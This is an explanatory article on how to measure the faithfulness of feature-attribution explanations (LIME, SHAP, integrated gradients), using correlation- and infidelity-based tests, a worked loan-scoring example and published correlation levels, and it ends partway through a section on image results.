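# How Faithful Must a Feature-Attribution Explanation Be? Measures and Cut-offs

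## What a feature attribution claims, and what it means for it to be faithful

A feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It gives each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, an applicant's income) an attribution score for its contribution to that output. People want such explanations because the models in wide use, deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, carry out far too many operations for anyone to work out the reason for an output from their parameters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines an attribution as faithful to the extent that it accurately represents the model's behaviour on the input it explains. Researchers measure faithfulness in several ways, and a common one correlates the scores with changes in the output when features are removed.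 A cut-off is a value of such a measure at or above which someone accepts an explanation as faithful enough, and setting one requires knowing what the explanation claims.

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants for risk and refuses anyone who scores above 50. Its model starts at 50 points, subtracts half a point for every thousand dollars of yearly income, and adds 10 points for each missed payment and 0.4 points for every thousand dollars of debt. An applicant with an income of 40,000 dollars, two missed payments and 15,000 dollars of debt scores 56, so the bank refuses her. The model is linear, meaning that each feature adds its own amount regardless of the other features' values. The obvious attribution multiplies each coefficient by the applicant's value for that feature, which gives −20 for income, +20 for missed payments and +6 for debt.

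On those scores, her income counted in her favour because it was compared with an income of zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that the simple product hides this comparison. The bank would more naturally compare her with a typical approved applicant, say one with an income of 60,000 dollars, no missed payments and 10,000 dollars of debt, who scores 24. Against that reference, her income adds 10 points of risk, her missed payments 20 and her debt 2, which together make up the 32-point gap between their scores. Changing the reference has switched her income from helping her to hurting her, although the model and the applicant are the same.

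Removing a feature means replacing its value with a substitute, called its baseline value. The output drop is the model's score on the original input minus its score after removal. The choice of baseline can change a feature's attribution score even in a simple model. In one of Chen and colleagues' linear examples, a man's gender gets an attribution score of 0 or −10 depending only on which sex is coded as zero. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of 105 works, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions of this kind, and that scores are meaningful only relative to them.

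### How the main methods produce scores

Gradient methods treat a complicated model as if it were linear near the input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the derivative of an image classifier's score with respect to each pixel and use the size of that derivative as the pixel's importance.

The gradient is a misleading attribution wherever the model's output has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the feature produced the entire rise. The paper's method, integrated gradients, averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from a baseline input to the actual input and multiplies it by the change in that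 feature, so that the scores add up to the difference in output between the two inputs.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which switches random sets of features off, records the model's output each time, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples close to the original input. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution scores.

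*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. SHAP adds the features one at a time, measures how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

Two of these methods can give different attributions without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the first number is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Shapley's averaging gives each number half the credit, since whichever is changed second from its baseline value raises the output from 0 to 1. They write that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

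### What the scores claim about the model

Now let the bank's model count missed payments only for applicants who earn less than 50,000 dollars. The refused applicant still scores 56 and the reference applicant still scores 24. But income and missed payments now interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Shapley averaging gives income 20 points, missed payments 10 and debt 2. Swapping in the reference values shows how well those scores describe the model:

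| Features removed | Output drop the scores predict | Actual output drop |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 |
| Missed payments | 10 | 20 |
| Debt | 2 | 2 |
| Income and missed payments | 30 | 30 |
| All three | 32 | 32 |

No other choice of scores would get every row right, because income alone requires a score of 30 and missed payments alone require 20, but the two scores must add up to 30.

Whether this attribution is faithful depends on how one reads it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reader can take an attribution as a prediction of how far the output will move, as a ranking of the features, or as a selection of the few that matter most. Read as a prediction, the bank's attribution is off by 10 points on two single-feature removals. It is correct as a ranking (30, 20 and 2 fall in the same order as 20, 10 and 2) and as a list of the two main reasons for refusal. American lenders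 must by law tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and what they send is close to that last reading. Shanklin and colleagues therefore consider the general demand for faithfulness incomplete until somebody says what the explanation is for. Cut-offs have the same problem, because a high value on a measure that tests predictions supports a different claim from a high value on one that tests the top features.

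### Faithful, plausible, or merely in agreement

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and insist on distinguishing it from faithfulness. A loan officer who reads that an application was rejected because of missed payments will find the explanation convincing, because missed payments are a sensible reason to refuse a loan. That judgment is based on what the officer knows about lending and provides no information about what the model computed.

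Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply correct explanations to compare against. They also warn against scoring explanations by how well people perform when using them. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's errors, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

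Experiments give this worry some support. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, produces pictures strikingly similar to those of several attribution methods. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people the output of a model that predicted failure in the bar exam for every Black man and success for everyone else. Some participants saw little beyond the candidate's profile and the decision. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures plus charts and similar past candidates. The added material was accurate but irrelevant to how the model worked. The group with the most material followed the model 82.6% of the time, against 69.5% for the rest, and trusted it more than the group with the least. Nobody correctly described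 what the model relied on, and only three people came partly close. None of the displays contained attribution scores, so the experiment is evidence about explanatory material in general, but it makes it hard to argue that people would notice an unfaithful attribution by looking at it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), two methods of training models to produce better-looking explanations raised plausibility more consistently than they raised a perturbation-based measure of faithfulness.

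An explanation can agree with a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produces them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and never uses race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation such as "predicted to be arrested because they are black" could reproduce the model's predictions fairly well and be false about what the model computes. According to *How do I fool you?* (2019), when features are correlated, even an explanation that agrees perfectly with the model can rely on entirely different features. Ordinary data cannot expose such an explanation, because the correlated features vary together. Exposing it requires changing one feature while holding the others fixed, which is the main reason tests of faithfulness work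 by removing features.

An explanation can also meet the accepted standard of faithfulness and still mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), examines models in which a selector picks some words from a text and a predictor decides from those words alone. The literature had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because they are everything the predictor saw. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by choosing words near the start for one class and near the end for the other. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions of the selected words, without the words themselves. On film reviews it predicted one model's decision 69% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On a medical dataset its accuracy for the same kind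 of model was barely above chance (33.45% against 33.33%), and successful prediction does not prove that the predictor used the code. Jacovi and Goldberg still concluded that the faithfulness requirement is "vague and incomplete", because it leaves out what readers will take an explanation to mean.

### From strict faithfulness to degrees

By 2020, many papers had found inputs on which an attribution method misrepresented the model and declared the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail this way eventually, because an explanation only approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. There are fewer possible explanations than ways for a complicated model to behave, so some explanation must stand for several behaviours and be wrong about at least one. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and wrote that further proofs that a given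 method falls short of it teach the field little.

The argument is sound for models complicated enough to need explaining, though "by definition" (their phrase) overstates it. The bank's first model is linear and has an attribution that predicts the effect of every removal exactly. As the table shows, the second model has no such attribution, because of a single interaction between two features. The argument establishes that errors exist somewhere, but not whether they are large, frequent, or in places that matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to replace the yes-or-no notion of faithfulness with a graded one, and they ask the field for definitions and tests that would let a researcher say when a method is "sufficiently faithful to be useful in practice".

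They suggest two routes. One is to judge faithfulness by model and task, since a method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. The other is to judge it by region of the input space, down to single inputs, so that people could rely on a method where it works even if it fails elsewhere. The bank's second model illustrates the second route. For anyone who earns more than 50,000 dollars, missed payments have no effect, so there is no interaction and the attribution against the reference applicant is exact. The errors occur only for poorer applicants who have missed payments.

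Rudin started from the same premise ("Explanations must be wrong") and drew the opposite conclusion. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten. If nobody can tell which cases are wrong, nobody can trust any of the explanations, so high-stakes decisions should use a model simple enough to read directly. Jacovi and Goldberg answer that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. They cite attention weights, which researchers had taken for a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on them. The disagreement depends on whether anyone can identify the wrong cases. If the errors cluster in a region that a bank can recognise, as in the example, the second route answers Rudin's objection. If they are scattered unpredictably, a high average does not help someone decide whether to trust a particular explanation.

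Later definitions treat faithfulness as a matter of degree but do not specify what degree is enough. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) leaves the choice of measure to the use, and allows that safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some kinds of input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a cut-off by defining faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance. An attribution's scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. The definition gives no number for the tolerance, so whoever applies it has to choose one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly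 and every test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

### Three decisions a cut-off might serve

A data scientist at the bank may only want to choose between LIME and SHAP. For that, a ranking is enough, and their absolute scores hardly matter unless both methods are so poor that she should use neither.

To decide whether to accept the chosen method for the lending system as a whole, the bank's risk department needs a minimum level of faithfulness, and it needs to check more than the average. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found that explanations agreed with the model less well for disadvantaged groups than across all data points, with a gap of up to 21%. A method with such a gap could still pass a cut-off set only on the overall mean. How strict to be, and about which errors, depends on the system. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) observe in *What Makes a Good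 Explanation?* that a refused borrower or a heart patient who acts on a listed feature needs that feature to be truly relevant, whereas a scientist looking for protein interactions can rule out false leads and would be more concerned about missing a true one.

A cut-off could also apply to each explanation separately, such as the letter sent to one applicant. Ribeiro and colleagues made a related distinction in 2016 between trusting a model and trusting one prediction enough to act on it. They noted that LIME can estimate how well its small linear model fits around each input and show the user that estimate. The cut-off would apply to that estimate. The bank's attributions are exact for everyone who earns over 50,000 dollars, but that doesn't help the woman with two missed payments, because she is in the region where they go wrong.

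## Measuring faithfulness as a correlation with the effect of removing features

A researcher can find where an attribution goes wrong by removing features and comparing the resulting drops in output with the scores. For example, the model f = 3a + 2b + c outputs 6 when a = b = c = 1. Setting a, b or c alone to its baseline value of zero lowers the output by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. Attribution scores of 3, 2 and 1 for a, b and c match these drops exactly.

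Researchers usually turn this agreement into one number with Pearson's correlation coefficient. If $\phi_i$ is the score of feature i, $\Delta_i$ is the output drop on removing it, and a bar marks an average over the features, the coefficient is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i - \bar\phi)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2}}$$

In the example, the scores and the drops both average 2 and differ from that average by 1, 0 and −1. The top of the fraction is 2 and the bottom is √2 × √2 = 2, so r = 1.

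### Four versions of the correlation

The simplest version removes one feature at a time. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) record how far each removal lowers the probability a classifier gives to the class it originally predicted. They then correlate these drops with the attribution scores for each input and summarise the correlations across many inputs. This measure is now called the "faithfulness estimate".

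They used it to compare LIME and SHAP with their own network, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient it computes and adds up the products. To remove a feature from this network, they set its coefficient to zero, so they didn't need a baseline value. They consider this more reliable than blacking out pixels. It is also an easier test to pass, because deleting a term always lowers the sum by that term, regardless of how the output would change if the feature itself changed.

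Single removals give no information about what happens when several features go at once. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, therefore defined a property called sensitivity-n. An attribution has it if, for every subset S of exactly n features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

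where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the input with the features in S set to zero. When n is the total number of features, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero passes automatically. When n is 1, a method called occlusion does, because it uses each feature's own output drop as its score. None of the methods they studied passes at every n unless the model behaves linearly, so they measured how close each one came. For each n they drew 100 random subsets, correlated the summed scores with the output drops, and averaged the result over about a thousand inputs. They did this for values of n from 1 up to about 80% of the features, which gives a curve for each method.

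Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, keep to one subset size and allow any baseline. Their measure is the faithfulness correlation:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S:\,|S|=n}\left(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

To compute it for one explanation, a user takes these steps:

1. Choose a subset size n and a baseline value for each feature.
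2. Draw a random subset of n features.
3. Add up the attribution scores of the features in the subset.
4. Replace those features with their baseline values and record the output drop.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then correlate the sums with the drops.

In the small example with n = 2, removing a and b lowers the model's output by 5, removing a and c lowers it by 4, and removing b and c lowers it by 3. Each pair's scores add up to the drop in output, so the correlation is again 1.

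The experiment in the same paper departs from this definition. In each run, Bhatt and colleagues take at least 50 inputs and remove one random subset of features from each. They then compute the correlation, across inputs, between the average score of the removed features and the model's output on the modified input. The result measures a method's faithfulness on a dataset but gives no value for any single explanation.

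The fourth version, monotonicity correlation, asks how much worse the prediction would be for someone who did not know a feature's value. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, let feature i vary over its possible values while the others stay fixed, and average the resulting error:

$$e_i = \int \ell\big(f(x),\, f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ set to } z)\big)\; p(z)\, dz$$

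Here ℓ is a loss such as the squared error, and p is the probability of each value z. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks, between these errors and the absolute values of the scores. If each feature in the small example is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the expected squared errors are 3 for a, 1.33 for b and 0.33 for c. The errors are in the same order as the scores, so the correlation is 1.

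Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that measures of faithfulness do not need baselines in general. Their own measure uses a distribution instead of a single baseline value, but the user must still choose that distribution, including whether it should depend on the values of the other features. On a six-variable formula in which two variables had no effect, they obtained 0.99 for the plain gradient, 0.82 for the gradient multiplied by the input, 0.59 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for random scores. They say integrated gradients ranked one variable too low. But integrated gradients explains a difference from a baseline, while their measure concerns uncertainty about a value, and this mismatch may account for part of the gap. The plain gradient scored highest on the formula, but on a news excerpt it scored 0.00, the lowest of the three methods.

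| Measure | Features removed per trial | Replacement | Effect recorded | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | One | Baseline value, or a coefficient of zero | Drop in the predicted class's probability | Pearson |
| Sensitivity-n | n at random, over a range of n | Zero | Output drop | Pearson |
| Faithfulness correlation | n at random, one fixed n | Any baseline value | Output drop | Pearson |
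| Monotonicity correlation | One | Many values from a distribution | Expected loss | Spearman, on absolute scores |

### Infidelity, the squared-error counterpart

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists one more measure alongside the correlations in its online catalogue. This is infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define as the average squared gap between the change an attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

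$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

The vector I holds the amount by which the test lowers each feature, and the user chooses how to generate it. It can be the difference between the input and a baseline, the same difference for a random subset of features, or the difference between the input and a baseline with added noise. Lower infidelity means a more faithful explanation. In the small example, the scores 3, 2 and 1 have an infidelity of 0, and doubling all three raises it to 4.7 but leaves the correlation at 1.

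Yeh and colleagues preferred the squared error partly because it is easier to minimise. A least-squares regression that predicts the output changes from the perturbations gives the scores with the lowest infidelity. But a cut-off is harder to set for infidelity, which grows with the square of the model's output, than for a correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. When Yeh and colleagues removed random squares from images, gradient-based scores had an infidelity of 2.38 on handwritten digits, 15.99 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on the larger ones of ImageNet. With a limit of 1, the method would pass on ImageNet and fail on the other two, perhaps only because the outputs differ in size.

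The formula multiplies each score by the size of the change, so the scores should be per unit of a feature. The correlations above add scores up without multiplying, so each score should be a feature's whole contribution. Mixing up the two kinds can reverse a result. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. Scores of 1.05 and 10 correctly show where the next dollar would earn more, while scores of 105,000 and 10,000 correctly show where the forecast capital comes from. Setting each investment to zero in turn lowers the forecast by 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, so the second pair of scores has a correlation of 1 with the drops and the first pair has −1. Yeh and colleagues accordingly say the two kinds of explanation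 should be compared separately.

### What values of 1, 0 and below 0 mean

A Pearson correlation of 1 means that the drops rise in a straight line with the scores, though the scores may not equal the drops.

A coefficient of 0 means there is no such straight-line relation. In the small example, scores of 1, 3 and 1 for a, b and c give 0. Here a and c get the same score, although a has three times the effect of c, and b's high score makes no difference because its drop of 2 equals the average drop. Part of an attribution can therefore be wrong without affecting the coefficient.

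A negative correlation means that features with higher scores tend to have smaller effects. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 would give −1. A strongly negative value may mean that the explanation is badly wrong, but a correct explanation can also produce one if the test uses a different baseline from the method, drops the signs, or treats the method's gradients as contributions. A researcher who gets −0.8 should check for these mismatches before rejecting the method.

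The correlation is undefined if either the scores or the drops don't vary, because the formula then divides by zero, as Shanklin and colleagues note. For the model a + b + c at the same input, every feature has an output drop of 1. Scores of 1, 1 and 1 are exactly right, but their correlation with the drops is undefined. The same happens if the subset size equals the number of features, since only one such subset exists, or if the model's confidence is so high that no removal changes the output.

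When the drops are nearly equal, the correlation is defined but can mislead. Suppose the drops are 1.001, 1.000 and 0.999 and the scores are 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01. No score is off by more than 0.011, and infidelity would be below 0.0001, yet the correlation is −1. A cut-off on the correlation therefore needs a rule for inputs on which the drops barely vary, and leaving those inputs out changes the method's average correlation.

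### How the settings change the result

Bhatt and colleagues' results show how much depends on the user's choices. They tested six methods on a network that predicts sepsis from intensive-care records. They removed subsets of 10 or 20 features, replacing each feature with either zero or its average in the training data. Two of the methods, SHAP and Shapley sampling, estimate the same Shapley values in different ways. DeepLIFT is related to integrated gradients but faster.

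| Method | Size 10, zero | Size 10, average | Size 20, zero | Size 20, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Gradient | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

A different method scores highest in each column. With subsets of 20, the gradient ranks last of the six methods when the baseline is zero and first when it is the average. DeepLIFT would meet a cut-off of 0.8 in the first column but fall below 0.6 in all the others. Some of this variation is probably noise. The paper gives no spread for these averages, and two estimates of the same Shapley values should not have scores as far apart as 0.31 and 0.59. (The paper also describes seventeen extracted measurements, so subsets of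 20 make sense only if the network receives several inputs for some of them.) Even so, the table gives little support for any cut-off stated without its settings.

#### Baseline value

The small example shows why the baseline matters so much. Suppose a averages 0.9 in the data and b and c average zero. With these averages as the baseline, removing a lowers the output by only 0.3, while removing b or c still lowers it by 2 or 1, respectively. The correlation for the scores 3, 2 and 1 falls from 1 to −0.41, even though these scores exactly match the effects of setting each feature to zero.

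Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same dependence with the deletion test, which replaces pixels in order of their scores and tracks how quickly the output falls. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and replaced pixels with noise, constant colours and local averages, among others. The methods' ranking changed greatly with the replacement. They also proved that the problem arises in linear models. The gradient multiplied by the input is among the best possible methods if the test sets features to zero, but the plain gradient is among the best if the test adds uniform noise. This is because, as in the investment example, setting an investment to zero has a larger effect when the investment is large, whereas the effect of shifting it by a fixed amount depends only on its coefficient.

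Similarly, Yeh and colleagues proved that the gradient minimises infidelity for tiny changes to one feature, occlusion minimises it for the removal of one feature, and Shapley values minimise it for a particular way of drawing subsets. Each method scores best when the test uses the same comparison the method was built on. A high correlation under a matching baseline is therefore partly a check that the software computed the attributions correctly.

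Researchers usually remove a feature by setting it to zero. Ancona and colleagues call this choice "reasonable, although arbitrary", because an all-zero input often produces an output near zero for every class. The meaning of zero depends on how the data are scaled. In their digit images, the background was −1 and the pen stroke was 1, so "removing" a pixel turned it grey, halfway between the two. Replacement images are also not always neutral. When Picard and colleagues gave their classifier images containing only the baseline, it still confidently predicted some class for most baselines. Such images may also be unnatural inputs, on which the model's behaviour has little to do with the original prediction.

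#### Subset size and number of draws

Small subsets test whether the scores describe individual features, and large ones whether they describe features acting together. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell steadily as n grew, except on a shallow network that classified film reviews almost linearly, where all the methods reached the maximum correlation at nearly every n. They recommend occlusion for finding the few most important features and integrated gradients or DeepLIFT for capturing joint effects. Bhatt and colleagues write that faithfulness increases with subset size until the subset holds all the informative features, but in their sepsis results with a zero baseline it rose for three methods and fell for the other three.

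The shape of the subset matters too. Yeh and colleagues delete square patches from photographs because they argue that deleting scattered pixels removes little information, as the neighbouring pixels still show what was there. A user must also decide what counts as one feature. Ancona and colleagues treated a pixel's three colour channels as one feature, and for text they added up the scores of all 32 numbers that represented a word.

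Trying every subset is impractical when there are many features. With 17 features there are 24,310 subsets of size eight, and an image has far more. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their random sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. Two runs that draw different subsets will usually give different values for the same explanation.

Users can check some of these effects with Quantus, an open-source toolkit for evaluating explanations of neural networks (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023). Its documentation warns that a single parameter of a faithfulness test, such as the rule for replacing pixels, influences how the methods rank. Its *Tutorial Metric Parameterisation Analysis* has code for rerunning the faithfulness correlation on a small image classifier with different baseline values, patch sizes and numbers of runs. A developer who reruns the test this way before quoting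 a value can see whether an explanation meets a cut-off under all reasonable settings or only under one.

#### Type of correlation, output and score

Pearson's coefficient depends on the spacing of the scores, while Spearman's depends only on their order. In the small example, scores of 10, 2 and 1 have a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with the drops and a Spearman correlation of 1. Spearman's suits an explanation that people will read as a ranking. Pearson's is better if they will read it as a prediction of how much the output will change, though neither measures whether the predicted changes are the right size.

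A classifier's output can be a probability or a logit, the unbounded number from which the classifier computes the probability. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use probabilities, and Bhatt and colleagues use logits. If the 6 in the small example is a logit, the probability is 99.8%. Removing a lowers it to 95.3%, removing b to 98.2% and removing c to 99.3%. The drops in probability are no longer in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, and the correlation falls from 1 to 0.97. In a two-class model like this one, the single-feature drops have the same order either way, so a rank correlation would not change.

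The signs of the scores can matter more. If the model is instead 3a + 2b − 4c, removing c raises the output by 4. The signed scores 3, 2 and −4 match the drops in output, so their correlation with the drops is 1, but the correlation for their absolute values is −0.79. For this reason, Ancona and colleagues left out of their comparison methods that produce only absolute values, such as the early pixel maps based on the size of the derivative. Monotonicity correlation, however, requires absolute scores because it compares them with a loss that is never negative. Under the same assumptions as before, it gives this attribution a value of 1.

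#### Averaging over inputs

Most studies report one number for many inputs. Ancona and colleagues compute a correlation for each input and then average them, while Bhatt and colleagues, in their experiment, pool different inputs into a single correlation. Pooling can hide the fact that every explanation ranks its features in reverse order. Suppose one input has scores of 1, 2 and 3 and drops of 3, 2 and 1, and a second has scores of 11, 12 and 13 and drops of 13, 12 and 11. Each explanation has a correlation of −1, but the six pairs pooled have a correlation of 0.95, because the second input's scores and drops are all larger.

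Averaging separate correlations avoids this, but a mean of 0.5 could come from a method that scores about 0.5 on every input or from one that scores 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. A cut-off for single letters therefore has to apply to the correlation for each application, computed with a baseline and subset size chosen before anyone sees the result.

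## The correlation levels that published studies report and accept

After fixing a baseline value and a subset size, a user still has to decide how high the correlation should be, and published results are the obvious guide. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report average correlations from just below zero to 1. Averages above 0.75 are common for tabular data, but none of the image studies below reports one that high. The type of data explains only part of this gap, because the studies also differ in how they remove features and average the results.

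### What the studies measured

Two of the studies use tabular data. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) compares its own method with integrated gradients and with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) compares Kernel SHAP with LIME and with feature ablation, which scores each feature by how much the output drops when that feature is removed.

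*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) applies 15 methods to photographs of pets, flowers and everyday objects. *An Explainable AI Exploration of the Machine Learning Classification* (Schulze-Weddige, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2025) applies seven to brain scans. *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping* (Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) explains a model that screens Reddit posts for signs of depression. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 methods to models that process scanned documents.

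| Data | Study | Method | Features removed per trial | Trials | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables (9 datasets) | Caicedo and colleagues | Integrated gradients | One | One per feature | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| Tables (9 datasets) | Caicedo and colleagues | Kernel SHAP | One | One per feature | 0.76 to 1.00 |
| Tables (32 datasets) | Pereira and colleagues | Kernel SHAP | One | One per feature | 0.21 to 0.57 |
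| Tables (32 datasets) | Pereira and colleagues | LIME | One | One per feature | −0.10 to 0.50 |
| Tables (32 datasets) | Pereira and colleagues | Feature ablation | One | One per feature | 0.79 to 0.99 |
| Reddit posts | Karthiga and colleagues | SHAP | Top 1, 3, 5 and 10 words | Four | 0.89 |
| Photographs | Kavak and Wachinger | Fifteen methods | 7,526 at random (5%) | 100 | −0.01 to 0.21 |
| Photographs | Kavak and Wachinger | Fifteen methods | 3,136, grouped by score | 48 | 0.15 to 0.55 |
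| Brain scans | Schulze-Weddige and colleagues | GradCAM++ (best of seven) | One pixel | One per pixel | 0.49 |
| Documents | Saifullah and colleagues | Thirteen methods | 20%, 40% or 60% at random | 200 | Ranks in place of values |

### Tables: high values with several causes

Kernel SHAP's average correlation is at least 0.76 on every dataset in one study of tabular data and at most 0.57 in the other, although both studies remove one feature at a time. A likely reason is that they average at different stages. Caicedo and colleagues first average the size of each feature's scores over many inputs, then correlate those averages with the effects of removal. Pereira and colleagues compute a correlation for each explanation, then average the correlations.

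Averaging the scores before computing the correlation, like pooling inputs, can hide errors in every explanation. Suppose that removing income, missed payments and debt changes one bank applicant's risk score by 9, 1 and 4 points, and another's by 1, 7 and 3. If the bank swapped their explanations, each applicant's scores would be in the reverse of the correct order, a rank correlation of −1. But the averages over the two applicants would still be 5, 4 and 3.5, so the averaged scores would have a correlation of 1. A high correlation between averaged scores is evidence only that a method finds the features that matter to the model overall.

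The small number of samples may also have limited Kernel SHAP's performance in the larger study. Pereira and colleagues used 200 samples per explanation, while their datasets had 93 features on average. One dataset had 1,776 features, and 200 outputs are too few to determine a separate score for each.

High correlations are easier to reach on datasets with few features. All three methods that Caicedo and colleagues tested scored 1.000 on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements with four features. A random ordering of four features matches the correct ranking one time in 24.

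Integrated gradients did best in their study, scoring at least 0.95 on all nine datasets. They expected this, because the test and the method both compare the input with a baseline. Kernel SHAP compared each input with 50 background examples, which probably matches the test less closely. The gap between the two methods was widest on German Credit, a standard dataset of loan applicants, where integrated gradients scored 0.96 and Kernel SHAP 0.76. With a cut-off of 0.8, integrated gradients would pass and Kernel SHAP would fail, perhaps partly because of the baseline.

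Feature ablation benefits even more because, as Pereira and colleagues point out, it removes features much as the faithfulness estimate does. Its correlation would be 1 if both used identical settings, but its lowest group average was 0.79, so some settings must have differed.

LIME had the least consistent results, with averages for individual models ranging from −0.64 to 0.98. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the width of the neighbourhood from which LIME learns, which they had set to give most weight to samples very close to the input. Two of their three kinds of model consist of decision trees, whose output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so tiny changes to the input often have no effect. The low values may be due more to that setting than to LIME in general.

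The same study compared cases that all the models had classified correctly with cases that all had got wrong. Explanations of wrong predictions tended to be less faithful, especially LIME's. Among the weakest models, LIME's average fell from 0.08 on the correct cases to −0.10 on the wrong ones, but among the strongest models LIME did better on the wrong cases (0.50 against 0.25). A bank would still want to check whether its explanations are less faithful when the model is wrong, because wrongly refused applicants have the most to gain from a faithful explanation.

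### Images: low values, with an instructive exception

Integrated gradients, the best method on tabular data, had an average correlation of 0.02 on photographs when Kavak and Wachinger used it with its usual black baseline. Their test replaced random sets of pixel values with the average colour of the training images. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives black pixels a score of zero, even though replacing them may change the model's output.

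The mismatch explains only part of the low value. Drawing baselines from the dataset raised the average to just 0.06. The most successful method used images of random noise as baselines and averaged 0.07 with one image and 0.21 with sixteen. The gain from using more noise images suggests that noise in the individual pixel scores lowers the correlation. Whether an explanation passes a cut-off therefore depends partly on how much computation its user runs.

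The grouping of pixels has an even larger effect. Kavak and Wachinger also calculated the faithfulness estimate for the same explanations after sorting the pixel values by score and dividing them into 48 groups. The best method's average rose from 0.21 to 0.55. On photographs of pets, with one of the two networks, it rose from 0.34 to 0.74.

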